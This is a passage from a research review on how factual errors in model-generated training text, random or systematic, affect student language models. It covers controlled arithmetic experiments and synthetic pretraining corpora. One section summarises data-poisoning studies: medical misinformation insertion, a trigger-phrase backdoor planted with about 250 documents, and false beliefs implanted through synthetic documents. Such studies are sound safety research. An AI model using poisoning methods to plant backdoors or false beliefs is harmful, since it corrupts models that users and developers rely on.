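The evidence from software packages is mixed. In the study of 2023 and 2024 models, 81 percent of the distinct invented names were each produced by only one model. Churilov compared pairs of newer models and found that a pair shared an average of 22 percent of the names that either model invented. The highest overlap was 34 percent, between DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini.

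All five of Churilov's models invented the same 104 package names. These make up under 5 percent of the 2,282 distinct names in his data, but 42 percent of the references to nonexistent packages (2,699 of 6,363). A corpus with code from all five models would therefore contain many invented names that appear once and a small number that appear very often.

### Why stronger models may agree more

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agree more with each other, even when they come from different companies. For two models from different companies, their Helm regression predicts 74 percent agreement if both are one standard deviation above average in accuracy, and 52 percent if both are one standard deviation below. Hossain and colleagues found the same tendency among models that judge text, where the most accurate judges had the most strongly dependent errors, including judges from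 different providers.

One explanation is that models stop making scattered errors as they improve. A weak model guesses on many questions, and its guesses fall on different options. A strong model answers most of those questions correctly, so its remaining errors are on questions with a particularly tempting wrong answer. Tan and colleagues' results on model size fit this account.

Strong models may also have learned from much the same text. Churilov suggests that tutorials that call a package by an informal name could teach several models the same false name, and that models extend real naming conventions too far. Training one model on another's output could have a similar effect, though none of these comparisons tested that.

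Some of the agreement may come from mistakes in the tests. Suppose the answer key is wrong on 2 percent of questions, and two strong models each miss 5 percent of all questions independently. Both would be marked wrong for correct answers on about 1.8 percent of questions, and both would actually be wrong on only about 0.25 percent. Most of their shared "errors" would then be correct answers. The faulty key would matter much less for two weak models.

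### Obscure and well-known subjects

Models make more errors about obscure subjects, as FActScore showed with biographies. In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) measured this effect across the scientific literature. They gave three models the titles and years of 9,108 papers in eight fields and asked for the authors. The error rate was the number of invented and missing names divided by the number of distinct names in the true and generated lists combined. If a model attributes a paper by Smith and Lee to Smith and Jones, two of the three names are errors, so the rate is 67 percent.

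All three models had error rates above 98 percent on papers with two citations or fewer. On the most-cited papers, the rate was 36 percent for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each doubling of citations cut the odds of an error by about a third, after allowing for field, year and number of authors. That would reduce a 50 percent error rate to about 39 percent, but a 98 percent rate only to 97 percent. Of the 1.9 million papers from which the sample was drawn, 37 percent had two citations or fewer.

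These rates are higher than a developer should expect in practice, because the prompt didn't let the models decline. The errors also weren't all blind guesses. When GPT-4o chose from four author lists, it scored 79 percent on the least-cited papers after a correction for guessing. Its score fell but stayed well above chance when the wrong lists were made harder by swapping in a real collaborator of the first author.

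Zhong and colleagues found that for papers with a single author, the models gave 2.5 names on average, of which 2.3 were false. They didn't ask about the same paper repeatedly, so their study doesn't show whether the same false names recur. Even if the names differed every time, a student model trained on such references could learn that scientists rarely publish alone. French and Russian names appeared among the invented authors about as often as in the literature, but the models repeated a smaller set of them.

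The Rust study found patterns of this kind too. Excluding confusions with Rust's built-in modules, about a third of the invented names lacked a hyphen that the nearest real name had, such as "httpresponse" for "http-response". Among the more frequent inventions, 39 percent resembled names from other languages or systems. The study also found that 86 percent of occurrences were within five character edits of a real crate, but that is weak evidence of a pattern. Churilov found that even a two-edit limit matched 81 of his 104 shared names, because the registries he used contain millions of packages.

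### Which errors are random and which are systematic

| Kind of error | Repeats in one model | Other models share it | Closer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail missing from the training text, such as a birthday | seldom, in small tests | seldom | random |
| Authors of a little-cited paper | names untested; overlong lists recur | overlong lists, yes | random names, systematic list length |
| Confusion between two similar answers | yes, whenever the model is wrong | untested | systematic |
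| Invented package | 43% every time, 39% never | most names no, a few frequent ones yes | both |
| Built-in Rust module mistaken for a crate | yes, across many tasks | 55% of names | systematic |
| Miscounted letters | yes, within a narrow range | often | systematic |
| Tempting wrong option on a test | often | 42–87% agreement | systematic |

The averaging argument is right about many of the facts a model has never learned, but wrong about a substantial share of other errors. Invented packages are split roughly evenly between the two cases. These conclusions are less certain for ordinary prose, because most of the experiments used short answers or code. In a long document, earlier sentences also influence which false date or name the model writes, so its errors could vary more than when it answers the same question repeatedly.

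Temperature can also turn a random error into a systematic one. Suppose a model doesn't know where someone was born and gives four wrong towns probabilities of 30, 25, 25 and 20 percent. At a temperature of 1, any two of its documents would have about a one in four chance of naming the same town. At a temperature of 0, every document would name the most likely town, provided the context doesn't change those probabilities.

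## What training does with systematic errors

If a false statement is as common as the true one, a student can't use frequency to tell which is true. Training might still favor the truth for another reason, for example because correct statements fit together in a way that false ones don't. Krestnikov tested for this by training small models from scratch on text in which right and wrong answers are equally common.

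### Equal numbers of right and wrong answers

The main corpus has 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, with step-by-step solutions. Each problem appears twice, once solved correctly and once wrongly. In one version, the errors are random, so 6x + 15 − 4x might become 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In the other, every error on a given type of problem follows the same false rule. The false rule for brackets, for instance, multiplies only the first term, so a(b + c) becomes ab + c.

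After training, Krestnikov compared the probabilities that the model gave to the different solutions:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σ P(falseᵢ)].

The sum covers every wrong solution the error-writing program could have produced for the problem, an average of 12 in the random version. Half the solutions in the corpus are correct, so a model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training text has a share of exactly 50 percent. A higher share means that training favored correct solutions.

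In a model with 86 million parameters, the correct solution received 59.0 percent of the probability against random errors and 48.8 percent against the false rule. The second figure is slightly low because the false rule produces slightly shorter solutions, and shorter text gets a higher probability. Among solutions of equal length, it was 49.3 percent. A second mathematical corpus, with a different design, gave 59.4 and 50.1 percent. Training therefore moved about nine percentage points of probability toward the correct solution when errors were random, but none when they followed a rule.

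Smaller models did not favor correct solutions on the main corpus, even when the errors were random. Models with 3.5, 12 and 26 million parameters gave the correct solution 18.6, 31.6 and 44.1 percent of the probability, respectively. These shares don't show that the models favored the errors they were trained on, because very small models also give substantial probability to wrong solutions they never saw. After training on a related corpus with no errors, a model with 3.5 million parameters gave the correct solution only 64.1 percent of the probability.

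### The trouble with comparing two answers

Studies of contradictory training text have usually compared the correct answer with a single wrong one, which overstates how well training finds the truth. When errors take many forms, a model that only matches frequencies gives the correct answer a higher probability than any one error, so it passes this test even if training does not favor true answers.

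The effect is large in Krestnikov's data. In the 86-million-parameter model, the correct solution had a share of 77.6 percent against only the wrong solution that the corpus contained, compared with 59.0 percent against all possible wrong solutions. On the most common measure, the model rated the correct solution above that single wrong one 87.4 percent of the time.

This flaw invalidated the central experiment in the first version of Krestnikov's paper. When errors came from two false rules instead of one, the correct solution won 79 percent of comparisons instead of 47 percent, which he took as a sign that training filters out less consistent errors. When all the wrong answers were counted, the correct solution's share was 47.9 percent with one rule and 47.8 percent with two. The later version withdraws the claims that the preference for truth grows with the complexity of the false rules,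 that it exists at every model size, and that a consistent false rule does better than the truth.

The spread of random errors across different wrong answers is still useful to a developer, even though it spoils the comparison as a test of whether models prefer the truth. When the 86-million-parameter models wrote their own solutions, always picking the most probable token, those trained with random errors solved 52.8 percent of new problems and those trained with the false rule solved 35.5 percent. The averaging argument explains this 17-point gap, which is due more to the spread of errors than to any preference for the truth.

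### Errors that the student can predict

Krestnikov also tried an error between the two extremes. Each wrong answer was the correct product plus one of ten fixed numbers, selected by the last digit of one number in the problem. If that digit was 3, for example, the answer might always be 7 too high. The errors look varied across the corpus, but a model can learn to predict them. The table shows the correct solution's share, in percent, on problems that were not in the training text.

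| Errors in the training text | 418 million parameters | 1.12 billion | 3.08 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.8 | 55.5 | 56.6 |
| One false rule | 50.2 | 49.5 | 49.3 |
| Chosen by a digit in the problem | 44.7 | 43.8 | 43.7 |
| None | 97.9 | 98.1 | 99.0 |

When the choice depended on the sum of two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the share returned to about 49 percent. When it depended on a calculation that the models never learned, the share was 53 to 56 percent, about the same as for random errors, even though the problem completely determined these errors too. The harm from systematic errors therefore depended on whether the models could learn the pattern.

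In a direct comparison at 474 million parameters, the correct solution still beat the specific wrong one that fit the pattern, by about 65 to 35, so the third row of the table doesn't show that the models treated the errors as correct. The correct solution made up 43 percent of all solutions, the expected error roughly 24 percent, and other wrong answers the remaining third. A model that had only become less certain about its arithmetic could produce the same figures, and Krestnikov's saved data can't distinguish the two explanations.

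One exception is a rule that added the same number to the first multiplication in every problem and left the remaining steps correct. The correct answer prevailed over this rule at every model size, with a correct share of 55.6 percent at 86 million parameters and 62.6 percent at 3.5 million. The rule is about as consistent as an error can be, so consistency doesn't guarantee that an error survives. Krestnikov has no measured explanation for the rule's failure.

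The experiments are also small and narrow. The billion-parameter models trained on less than half of their corpus, with two runs per setting, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models. An older design with 413 million parameters barely favored the truth over random errors, at 51.2 percent, so the preference may depend partly on the architecture. Outside mathematics, he replaced every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo" in Wikipedia paragraphs. Models trained on equal amounts of the real and the altered text preferred the real paragraph in 46 to 49 percent of pairs, so they didn't filter out this consistent substitution either.

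Mathematics probably favors the truth, because a student can derive the right answer to a new problem from the consistent rules of arithmetic. Nothing in the rest of the corpus implies that a particular chemist was born in 1871, so a student that has seen 1871 and 1873 equally often has even less basis for choosing the right year.

### When the false rule is more common, or less

When the training text contains one false rule alongside the correct one, the model usually prefers the answer from the more common rule. In a 3.5-million-parameter model, the false answer won 72 percent of comparisons with the correct answer when 60 percent of the solutions followed the false rule, 85 percent when 70 percent did, and 90 percent when 80 percent did. Comparing two answers is fair here because the false rule allows only one wrong answer. A model that reproduced the frequencies perfectly would have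 chosen the false answer every time once more than half of the solutions followed the false rule, so this model followed the majority, but not completely. When the solutions were evenly split, the two rules did about equally well, which suggests that a false rule with 40 percent of the solutions would lose by about the same margin as it won by with 60 percent.

When most solutions are wrong, random errors have a very different effect from systematic ones. An 86-million-parameter model trained on four different random errors for each correct solution still gave the correct one a share of 36.1 percent, though it made up only 20 percent of the training examples.

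The best-known example of models learning a shared error comes from human text. In 2021 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a set of questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common false belief, such as the idea that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The models of the time often repeated the misconception, and the larger ones generally did worse. Krestnikov describes his false-rule experiment as a controlled form of the same observation. Models learned well despite scattered human errors, but they picked up many of the shared ones, so their success doesn't mean that human errors are harmless.

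### How many false documents it takes

A hallucination rarely makes up half of the text on a subject, so several research groups have inserted known numbers of false documents into training text to see how few are enough to affect the model.

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* that replacing 0.001 percent of the training tokens with medical misinformation made a model more likely to spread medical errors. Tangermann reports in *Poison the AI Well* that replacing one million of 100 billion tokens, using 2,000 articles about vaccines, increased harmful content by 4.8 percent. His headline's claim that "the Whole Thing Becomes Compromised" greatly exaggerates this increase.

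TechSpot also reports that more than 7 percent of the answers at this dose contained incorrect information. That figure includes errors the model would have made anyway, so it is weak evidence of the effect of the inserted text. In runs at higher doses, where misinformation replaced 0.5 or 1 percent of the text on the chosen topics, the models also produced more harmful content about other medical topics, according to the same report.

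The figure of 0.001 percent is misleading in another way, because it measures the 2,000 articles against the whole corpus. A student predicting the next word about vaccines is affected by their share of the text about vaccines. According to TechSpot, the study's 60 medical topics had about 14 million references in the original corpus, or some 230,000 per topic. On an average topic, 2,000 articles would amount to nearly 1 percent of the references, several hundred times their share of the whole corpus, though vaccines may be more or less common than the average topic.

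In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) show the same thing in an extreme form. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens and inserted documents designed to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack worked at every model size with 250 of these documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training tokens.

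The trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the corpus, so no other text contradicts what the model learns about it from the inserted documents. A corpus with a false date for a famous battle, by contrast, also contains thousands of correct ones. The result therefore doesn't show that 250 false articles could make any model believe anything, as people sometimes suggest when they cite it. The closest natural equivalent is a fact that nobody else has written about, such as a detail that a generator made up about an obscure person. Adding more text on other subjects doesn't dilute an error of this kind. In a related experiment by Souly and colleagues, however, continued training on clean text gradually weakened the effect, so a trained-in error can fade even if nothing contradicts it.

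### False facts that a model acts on

The strongest evidence that a model can adopt a false claim comes from experiments with much larger amounts of false text. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on 40,000 synthetic documents about one false claim, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. They repeated this for 24 claims. One was that cakes are usually baked at 450 °F, instead of the normal 350 °F.

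The trained models used most of these claims in tasks that didn't mention them, such as writing the software for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. Most of the false beliefs persisted when the researchers told the model that it had just learned something false and should reason from first principles, and when a second model argued against them over four turns. Stating the claim in the prompt was much less effective, since those models often abandoned the claim when challenged.

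False claims held up worst when they contradicted basic science that the model already knew. A model trained on the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could point out the mistake when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Most hallucinations are more plausible than the gravity claim, and plausible claims held up best in these tests.

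Slocum and colleagues used a single, large amount of training text, so their result doesn't show how much less would have been enough. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* found weak effects from up to 500 documents per fact. It also reports that comparison models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact held on to the false belief better when users pushed back, although the two sets of models also differed in how they were trained.

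In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) asked whether a model that gives a false answer also makes decisions based on it. They trained eight models on 1,000 statements per country of the form "The capital of France is Berlin". In a direct test, the models rated the false capital above the true one in 95.8 to 100 percent of cases. Each model then played a guessing game with eight cities on cards. A fixed program asked the model seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities, and picked the card that best matched the answers.

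With models trained on false capitals, the game picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with models trained on the true ones. The difference is small partly because the program can correct one wrong answer out of seven. But the false fact also had less influence on single questions than on sentence completion. When a question separated the true capital from the false one, the smallest model gave the answer that fit the false capital 42 percent of the time, compared with 27 to 29 percent after training on the true capitals. It had learned to complete a sentence with "Berlin" without fully replacing what it knew about France.

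The false statements also caused errors that had no obvious connection to them. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy in the game fell 26 points, from 88.1 to 61.7 percent, but it chose the false capital only 10 points more often. When some answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the program can pick a third city. A correct answer also didn't guarantee a correct decision. After 500 statements per country, the smallest model still favored the true capital for some countries, but those countries made up 26 of the 63 games in which its choice switched from the true capital to the false one.

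Correcting the error afterwards worked badly in one experiment. When false statements had replaced the true ones, further training on the true capitals brought the model's direct answers back to at least 96 percent correct, but its accuracy in the game was 10.8 percent, slightly worse than picking a card at random. Models that had never seen the false statements scored 88.4 percent after the same training. When the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones, accuracy fell much less, from 88.8 to 82.7 percent. This part of the study used one small model and three runs, so the size of the effect may differ in other models, but the result is a reason to remove a known error before training rather than plan to fix it later.

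Tian and Rizoiu's second test used real misinformation. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, people posted on Facebook that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them over deliberately lit fires. The researchers trained a model on 100 passages from such posts, which made up 1.76 percent of the training tokens. Afterwards, 15 of the model's 36 accounts of the fires stated that people had been arrested for arson, compared with 3 after training on corrected posts and 1 after training on neutral text. Only 7 of the 15 false accounts gave the number 183.

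In a follow-up, passages that gave the correct number, 24, but called the charges "arrests for arson" still led to false claims about arrests in 58 percent of answers. Changing charges to arrests was enough to produce false claims, even with the right number. A filter that compares only numbers would miss this change, as well as the opinions presented as facts in Hagar and colleagues' study.

Standard benchmarks detect very little of this. Alber and colleagues found that their corrupted models scored as well as clean ones on the usual medical tests. In one of Tian and Rizoiu's models, accuracy on a broad test of 14,042 questions was 0.31 points lower after training on false text than after training on truthful text, a difference that could be due to chance.

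### Planted errors and accidental ones

These experiments show that a student can learn a false statement from a tiny part of its training text. But the inserted errors differ from hallucinations in several ways, so the results don't establish that a student will learn most of a generator's mistakes.

Someone who plants an error makes every planted document support one claim, whereas a generator produces many different errors and repeats only some of them, as with the invented software packages. A synthetic corpus can therefore contain a huge number of errors even though most of them appear only a few times. Suppose a corpus of 100 million documents contains a million false claims. If they are all different, each appears once, far below the doses in these studies. If a thousand distinct claims account for half the total, each of those appears 500 times on average.

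The subjects are different too. Researchers usually choose facts the model already knows, such as the capital of France, so that they can see the answer change. This makes the test harder, since the new text has to overcome what the model learned in pretraining. Hallucinations are more common on obscure subjects, where the student may have little knowledge to overcome. Twenty false documents, too few to change the model's answer about the capital of France, could easily be most of what has been written about a minor chemist.

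Timing also matters. Slocum et al. and Tian & Rizoiu added false documents to models that had finished pretraining, in short runs where those documents made up a large share of the text or appeared in many copies. Errors in a pretraining corpus are scattered among trillions of other tokens. The medical study and Souly et al. are closer to that situation. The medical study tested actual false claims and found a small effect, while Souly et al. tested a behavior that no correct text contradicted.

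The dose studies show that models can learn a repeated error, and roughly how many copies that takes. An error about a well-known fact probably has to appear thousands of times, while a few hundred copies or fewer may be enough for an obscure fact. Applying this to a particular corpus requires knowing how often its most common errors recur, which none of these studies measured.

### Learning which documents to distrust

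In the cases so far, the student has either learned the truth despite a false statement or memorized the false statement. It could also learn that certain kinds of document are unreliable and not repeat their claims in other contexts.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, explain why ordinary training would reward this. In their simplest setting, each training text states two facts about unrelated subjects. With probability ρ (here not the error correlation) both statements are true, and otherwise both are random. A student that has noticed the first statement is false can stop expecting the second to be true. If there are many possible wrong answers, knowing whether the text is reliable lowers the penalty for predicting the second fact by

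H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits on average. The saving is greatest, at 1 bit, when half the texts are true. When 99 percent are true it is only 0.08 bits.

Even with that small reward, a small model learned to distinguish true texts from false ones. When 99 percent of the texts were true, it memorized the facts within about 1,000 training steps and at first predicted the correct second fact in every text. After about 7,500 steps, it began to represent true and false texts differently, and became less confident in the correct answer after a false first statement. The distinction also appeared with 99.9 percent true texts but not when every text was true, so a model apparently has to be trained on some false statements to learn to recognize them.

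Pretrained models show something similar. Ravfogel and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B sentences about the languages people speak. After two false sentences, the model assigned the correct ending of the next sentence less than a quarter of the probability it assigned after two true ones. The model seems to have learned that errors come in groups.

Whether they do in real text is less certain. As evidence, Ravfogel and colleagues report that 2.09 percent of the events in a collection of articles are labeled "certain-false", and that two such events appear in the same article about twice as often as chance would predict. But the label doesn't mark errors. It comes from *MAVEN-Fact* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024), whose annotators judged each event from the text alone, and it means that the text presents the event as definitely not having happened. In the true sentence "The army did not attack the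 town", the attack is certain-false. The 2.09 percent happens to be close to the unsupported "2 to 3 percent" figure for web text, but it measures how often articles mention events that they say didn't take place. The clustering shows only that some articles do so more than others.

Other evidence does suggest that errors cluster. They did in the study by Hagar and colleagues, and everyday experience suggests that some websites are much less accurate than others. A student could therefore learn real differences in reliability.

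This method helps a student model with errors that the rest of the corpus contradicts, but it wouldn't protect the student from every systematic error. In Ravfogel and colleagues' experiments, the "true" answer is the one that appears most often with a subject. If a generator has put the same wrong date into most of the documents about a treaty, a student using this method would treat that date as true and the few documents with the right date as less reliable.

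Recognizing unreliable text also doesn't make a student ignore it. Training still rewards the student for predicting such text, errors included, just as Krestnikov's models learned to expect errors that followed a digit. The benefit appears only if the student's answers to users draw on what it learned from reliable documents. Models aren't good at keeping sources apart, even with explicit instructions. *The SMeL Test* (2025) gave models one reliable and one unreliable source in a prompt and told them to ignore the unreliable one. When GPT-4o summarized a Reddit text alongside one from an encyclopedia or a newspaper, the Reddit text influenced 60 to 79 percent of its summaries. The test covers reading, not training, but it suggests that we can't easily assume a student will sort its sources correctly without being told which ones to doubt.

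How training handles errors in model-written text depends largely on whether the errors leave any visible sign. Gwern's suggestion that a new model can learn to discount GPT-3's mistakes is plausible because GPT-3 had a recognizable style and many of its mistakes were obvious. A modern generator is equally fluent on subjects where it is accurate and subjects where it isn't. A model trained on its text can learn to recognize its style, but the style doesn't indicate which of two confidently stated dates is wrong.

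## Results of pretraining on model-written text

Experiments with planted errors show what a student model can learn from false text. The evidence on actual synthetic corpora usually comes from training one model on the corpus and another on web pages, then comparing their test scores. The models trained on synthetic text often do well, even in one case where the synthetic pages had several times as many errors as the web pages. The effect of the errors is harder to determine, because synthetic text differs from web pages in many other ways.

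### A corpus with counted errors

*Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to get more training text from a fixed collection of web pages without using a stronger model.

1. Search the collection for pairs of related pages, such as a research paper and the computer code that implements it.
2. Train a model with 3 billion parameters to write the second page of a pair when given the first.
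3. Have this generator write new pages from single ones, and train a new model of the same size on the real and generated pages together.

The generated pages take their subjects from the source texts but not most of their facts, so the method is close to writing from memory rather than paraphrasing. Given a forum post about coffeehouses in San Diego, the generator wrote an essay on espresso machines and, on another attempt, an article comparing the city's coffee with New York's. In the article, San Diego has just under 100 coffee shops, almost half of them on one avenue, figures that the generator almost certainly made up.

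Yang and colleagues used a language model to sort 10,000 pages of each kind into three groups: pages with at least one factual error, pages with no error, and pages with nothing checkable, such as a diary or an opinion piece. The last column of the table leaves out the uncheckable pages.

| Pages | Nothing checkable, % | No error found, % | At least one error, % | With errors, % of checkable pages |
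|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 31.4 | 66.7 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Generated, larger experiment | 31.9 | 59.4 | 8.7 | 12.7 |
| Generated, smaller experiment | 34.4 | 50.5 | 15.1 | 23.0 |

The generator in the larger experiment was trained on 50 billion tokens of web text instead of 10 billion, which probably explains its lower error rate. Its mistakes were plausible. In one generated article, the footballer Frank Lampard plays for Chelsea in a Champions League final in Lisbon in 2007, but Chelsea never played in a final there. In another, the German glue maker UHU is in the Netherlands.

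These are document error rates, and they are probably too low. The judge was given only the page, with no source to check it against, and didn't split it into claims. If a typical page makes 30 claims, the 2.6 percent for real pages corresponds to about one false claim in 1,100. Studies of Wikipedia and newspapers suggest far more errors than that, so the judge must have missed many. It may also have missed more on the real pages, because a journalist's slip is harder to spot than a small model's blunder. The gap between real and generated pages could therefore be smaller than it looks.

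In the smaller experiment, one student model was trained on 10 billion tokens of real pages, repeated 20 times. Another was trained on the same pages, repeated 12.5 times, plus 75 billion tokens of generated pages. If faulty pages are of average length, about 6.8 percent of the second student's training text came from pages with a detectable error, nearly four times the first student's share. Yet the second student averaged 50.0 percent accuracy on six question-answering tests, compared with 47.7 percent for the first. It also scored higher on TriviaQA, a trivia test, with 25.9 percent compared with 22.5. In the larger experiment, where generated pages made up an eighth of the training text, the average rose from 55.4 to 56.2 percent.

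This is good evidence that a few percent more faulty pages need not ruin a student's factual knowledge. But the alternative was training on the same pages 20 times, which is a weak baseline. A third student, given 200 billion tokens of different real pages, averaged 53.2 percent and gained more than twice as much on TriviaQA. Errors may account for part of that gap, but the additional real pages also contained many facts that a generator trained on 10 billion tokens couldn't have learned.

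Yang and colleagues also varied the number of generated tokens from zero to 100 billion. Most question-answering scores peaked at around 75 billion, while the students kept getting better at predicting two collections of held-out text. Accumulating errors could produce this pattern, because wrong names and dates hardly affect cross-entropy. The loss of real text could also produce it, since each additional generated token replaced a real one.

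### Better facts or better text

*Recycling the Web* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect on factual knowledge more directly. Its method, REWIRE, gives Llama 3.3 70B a web page as a rough draft. The model identifies the page's purpose, plans an improved version and writes it. A filter then keeps the best-scoring tenth of the rewrites. About 82 percent of the kept rewrites come from pages that developers would normally discard as low quality.

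Adding the rewrites to good web pages raised a 7-billion-parameter student's score on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, from 0.234 to 0.266. Its average on a group of world-knowledge tests rose from 0.513 to 0.543. A 3-billion-parameter student also improved on both. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the rewrites improved truthfulness and knowledge despite the risk of hallucination.

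The gains are less impressive on closer inspection. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so the larger student answered about 26 more correctly, and chance alone could produce that difference in a single pair of runs. Both scores are also close to random guessing. The world-knowledge group has seven tests, including MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which the student's score rose from 0.326 to 0.447. If the seven count equally, MMLU alone accounts for 1.7 of the 3 points gained. Small models often do badly on MMLU partly because they can't handle its format, so some of this gain may come from handling the format better.

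Part of the remaining gain may come from facts that the rewriting model adds. One original page, a clumsy text about surgery without blood transfusions, discusses costs. The rewrite adds that such surgery reduces the risk of complications from transfusions, which is true but isn't in the source. Another original is machine-made gibberish that repeats the phrase "insert excel into onenote". Llama turned it into a tutorial with three methods, and nearly every fact in the tutorial must have come from the model's weights. Nguyen and colleagues didn't check whether the added claims were true.

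Clearer writing or less repetition could also explain the gain. The student with rewrites trained on each page twice, while the other student trained on each page four times. Nguyen and colleagues tested repetition by training a third student on twice as much good web text. It averaged 42.5 percent on 22 general tests, compared with 42.0 for the student trained on the original web text and 44.5 for the one trained on the mixture with rewrites. Less repetition therefore explains little of the general improvement. Nguyen and colleagues report no TruthfulQA or world-knowledge scores for the third student, so we don't know whether the same is true of factual knowledge.

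NVIDIA's Wikipedia-style rephrasings mostly keep to the facts on the page, while REWIRE's freer versions add content. Student models with 3 billion parameters averaged 36.8 percent when trained on web text mixed with NVIDIA's rephrasings and 37.5 percent when REWIRE's versions were mixed in at the same proportion. The two sets also differ in their source pages and prompts, so the 0.7-point difference could have several causes, but the freer rewriting did no visible harm on these tests.

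### Larger and smaller generators

Niklaus and colleagues at Hugging Face, who built the FinePhrase corpus, tested five sizes of Google's Gemma 3 as generators and found that going above about a billion parameters did not produce better students. Larger generators know more and make fewer mistakes, so they should have produced better students if hallucinations in training text did a lot of damage. Each generator turned web pages into math problems with worked solutions, and each student trained on equal amounts of these and the original pages. The table gives the students' average scores on 12 tests.

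| Student's parameters | 270M generator | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million | 11.0 | 12.1 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 1.2 billion | 13.8 | 15.3 | 15.1 | 14.7 | 14.8 |
| 2.9 billion | 13.8 | 16.0 | 14.8 | 16.4 | 15.7 |
| 6.2 billion | 14.4 | 16.9 | 16.7 | 17.1 | 16.7 |

Only the smallest generator was clearly worse. In repeated runs of a related experiment, scores typically varied by 0.2 to 0.5 points between random seeds, so many of the differences in the last four columns could be noise. The 1-billion-parameter generator's lead over the largest one shrinks from 0.64 points for the smallest student to 0.16 for the biggest, and it might disappear for students as large as commercial models.

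The average also combines scores that moved in opposite directions. For the student with 1.2 billion parameters, moving from the 1B to the 27B generator lowered the score on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, from 53.8 to 42.1. That drop alone lowers the average by about a point, which is more than the larger generator's deficit. On GSM8K, a test of grade-school math, the score rose with every increase in generator size, from 10.6 to 14.3. TriviaQA and MMLU scores barely changed between the 1B and 27B generators. This makes sense if the generator's ability matters mainly when it has to work something out, as in a math solution, and much less when it can copy facts from the page.

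DatologyAI, which sells data curation, got similar results. In *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining*, Maini, Dorna and colleagues (2025) had Llama models of three sizes rephrase the same web text. Models trained on the 1-billion-parameter model's versions averaged 47.3 percent on 14 tests, compared with 48.8 percent for the 3-billion model's and 49.2 percent for the 8-billion model's. They also compared four generators from different developers. The best results came from training on text by OLMo 2, which itself had the lowest test scores of the four.

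These comparisons don't show that errors are harmless, because they use a generator's size as a proxy for its accuracy. Equal scores could mean that the smaller generator's extra errors did no damage. It may also have made few extra errors, since rewriting a page takes little knowledge, or its text may have had another advantage that offset them. We would need to count the errors to tell these explanations apart.

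Niklaus and colleagues checked the equations in 10,000 math rewrites from each of six small generators. SmolLM2 got 57.3 percent of its equations right, while Qwen 3, a model of the same size, got 78.9 percent. Yet models trained on SmolLM2's rewrites scored higher, averaging 16.6 across four rewriting formats against 14.5 for those trained on Qwen 3's. On the math benchmark GSM8K they scored 11.7 against 11.5, a difference well within the variation between formats.

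Niklaus and colleagues attribute SmolLM2's success to variety. Of Qwen's 10,000 math rewrites, 7,619 began with the same ten characters, and there were only 40 different openings, compared with 1,897 for SmolLM2. This advantage evidently outweighed any harm from the wrong equations. The harm may also have been too small for these tests to detect. A student trained on ordinary web text alone scored 10.9 on GSM8K, so neither generator's text improved its students' arithmetic much. If the wrong answers were scattered, their effects would also tend to average out.

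Samples from FinePhrase show errors a small generator can make even when it has a source. SmolLM2 rewrote a page about the architect Paul Revere Williams as a tutorial, which correctly calls him the first Black fellow of the American Institute of Architects. Its FAQ based on the same page says he was inducted into the institute's "first Black Fellowship", as if that were an organization. Another FAQ explains cardiac output as "cardiac stroke volume and cardiac output combined", which is circular. Cardiac output is stroke volume multiplied by heart rate.

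### Rephrased text and generated textbooks

A generator's own knowledge should matter more when it writes textbooks from memory. Maini and colleagues compared Cosmopedia, a corpus of this kind, with simple summaries of web pages. Mixtral 8x7B wrote Cosmopedia's textbooks, stories and blog posts from prompts about chosen topics, while a model with 8 billion parameters wrote the summaries. They trained a student model on each kind of text, mixed equally with good web pages for a total of 20 billion tokens. The student trained with Cosmopedia averaged 47.1 percent, and the one trained with summaries averaged 46.7 percent. A student trained on the web pages twice averaged 45.5 percent.

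If hallucinations in the textbooks had done much damage, training on the summaries should have given better results. However, Mixtral is the larger generator, and its additional knowledge may have offset its mistakes.

In another of the company's experiments, Maini and colleagues cut documents in half, kept only the second halves, and had Llama 3.1 8B invent text to follow them. Llama therefore could not recite a missing half that it might have seen in training. A student model trained on equal parts real text and continuations scored 46.2 percent, the same as one trained on the complete original documents. The continuations presumably contain many made-up details, but on these tests they were as useful as real text.

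A much larger study found generated textbooks less useful. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models on web text, rephrased web text, generated textbooks and mixtures of these, then measured how well each model predicted held-out text. Models trained only on rephrased text learned no faster than models trained only on web text. With large training budgets, models trained on one-third rephrased and two-thirds web text reached the same prediction error (cross-entropy) five to ten times faster than models trained only on web text. Models trained only on textbooks did notably worse on many kinds of text, especially with small budgets.

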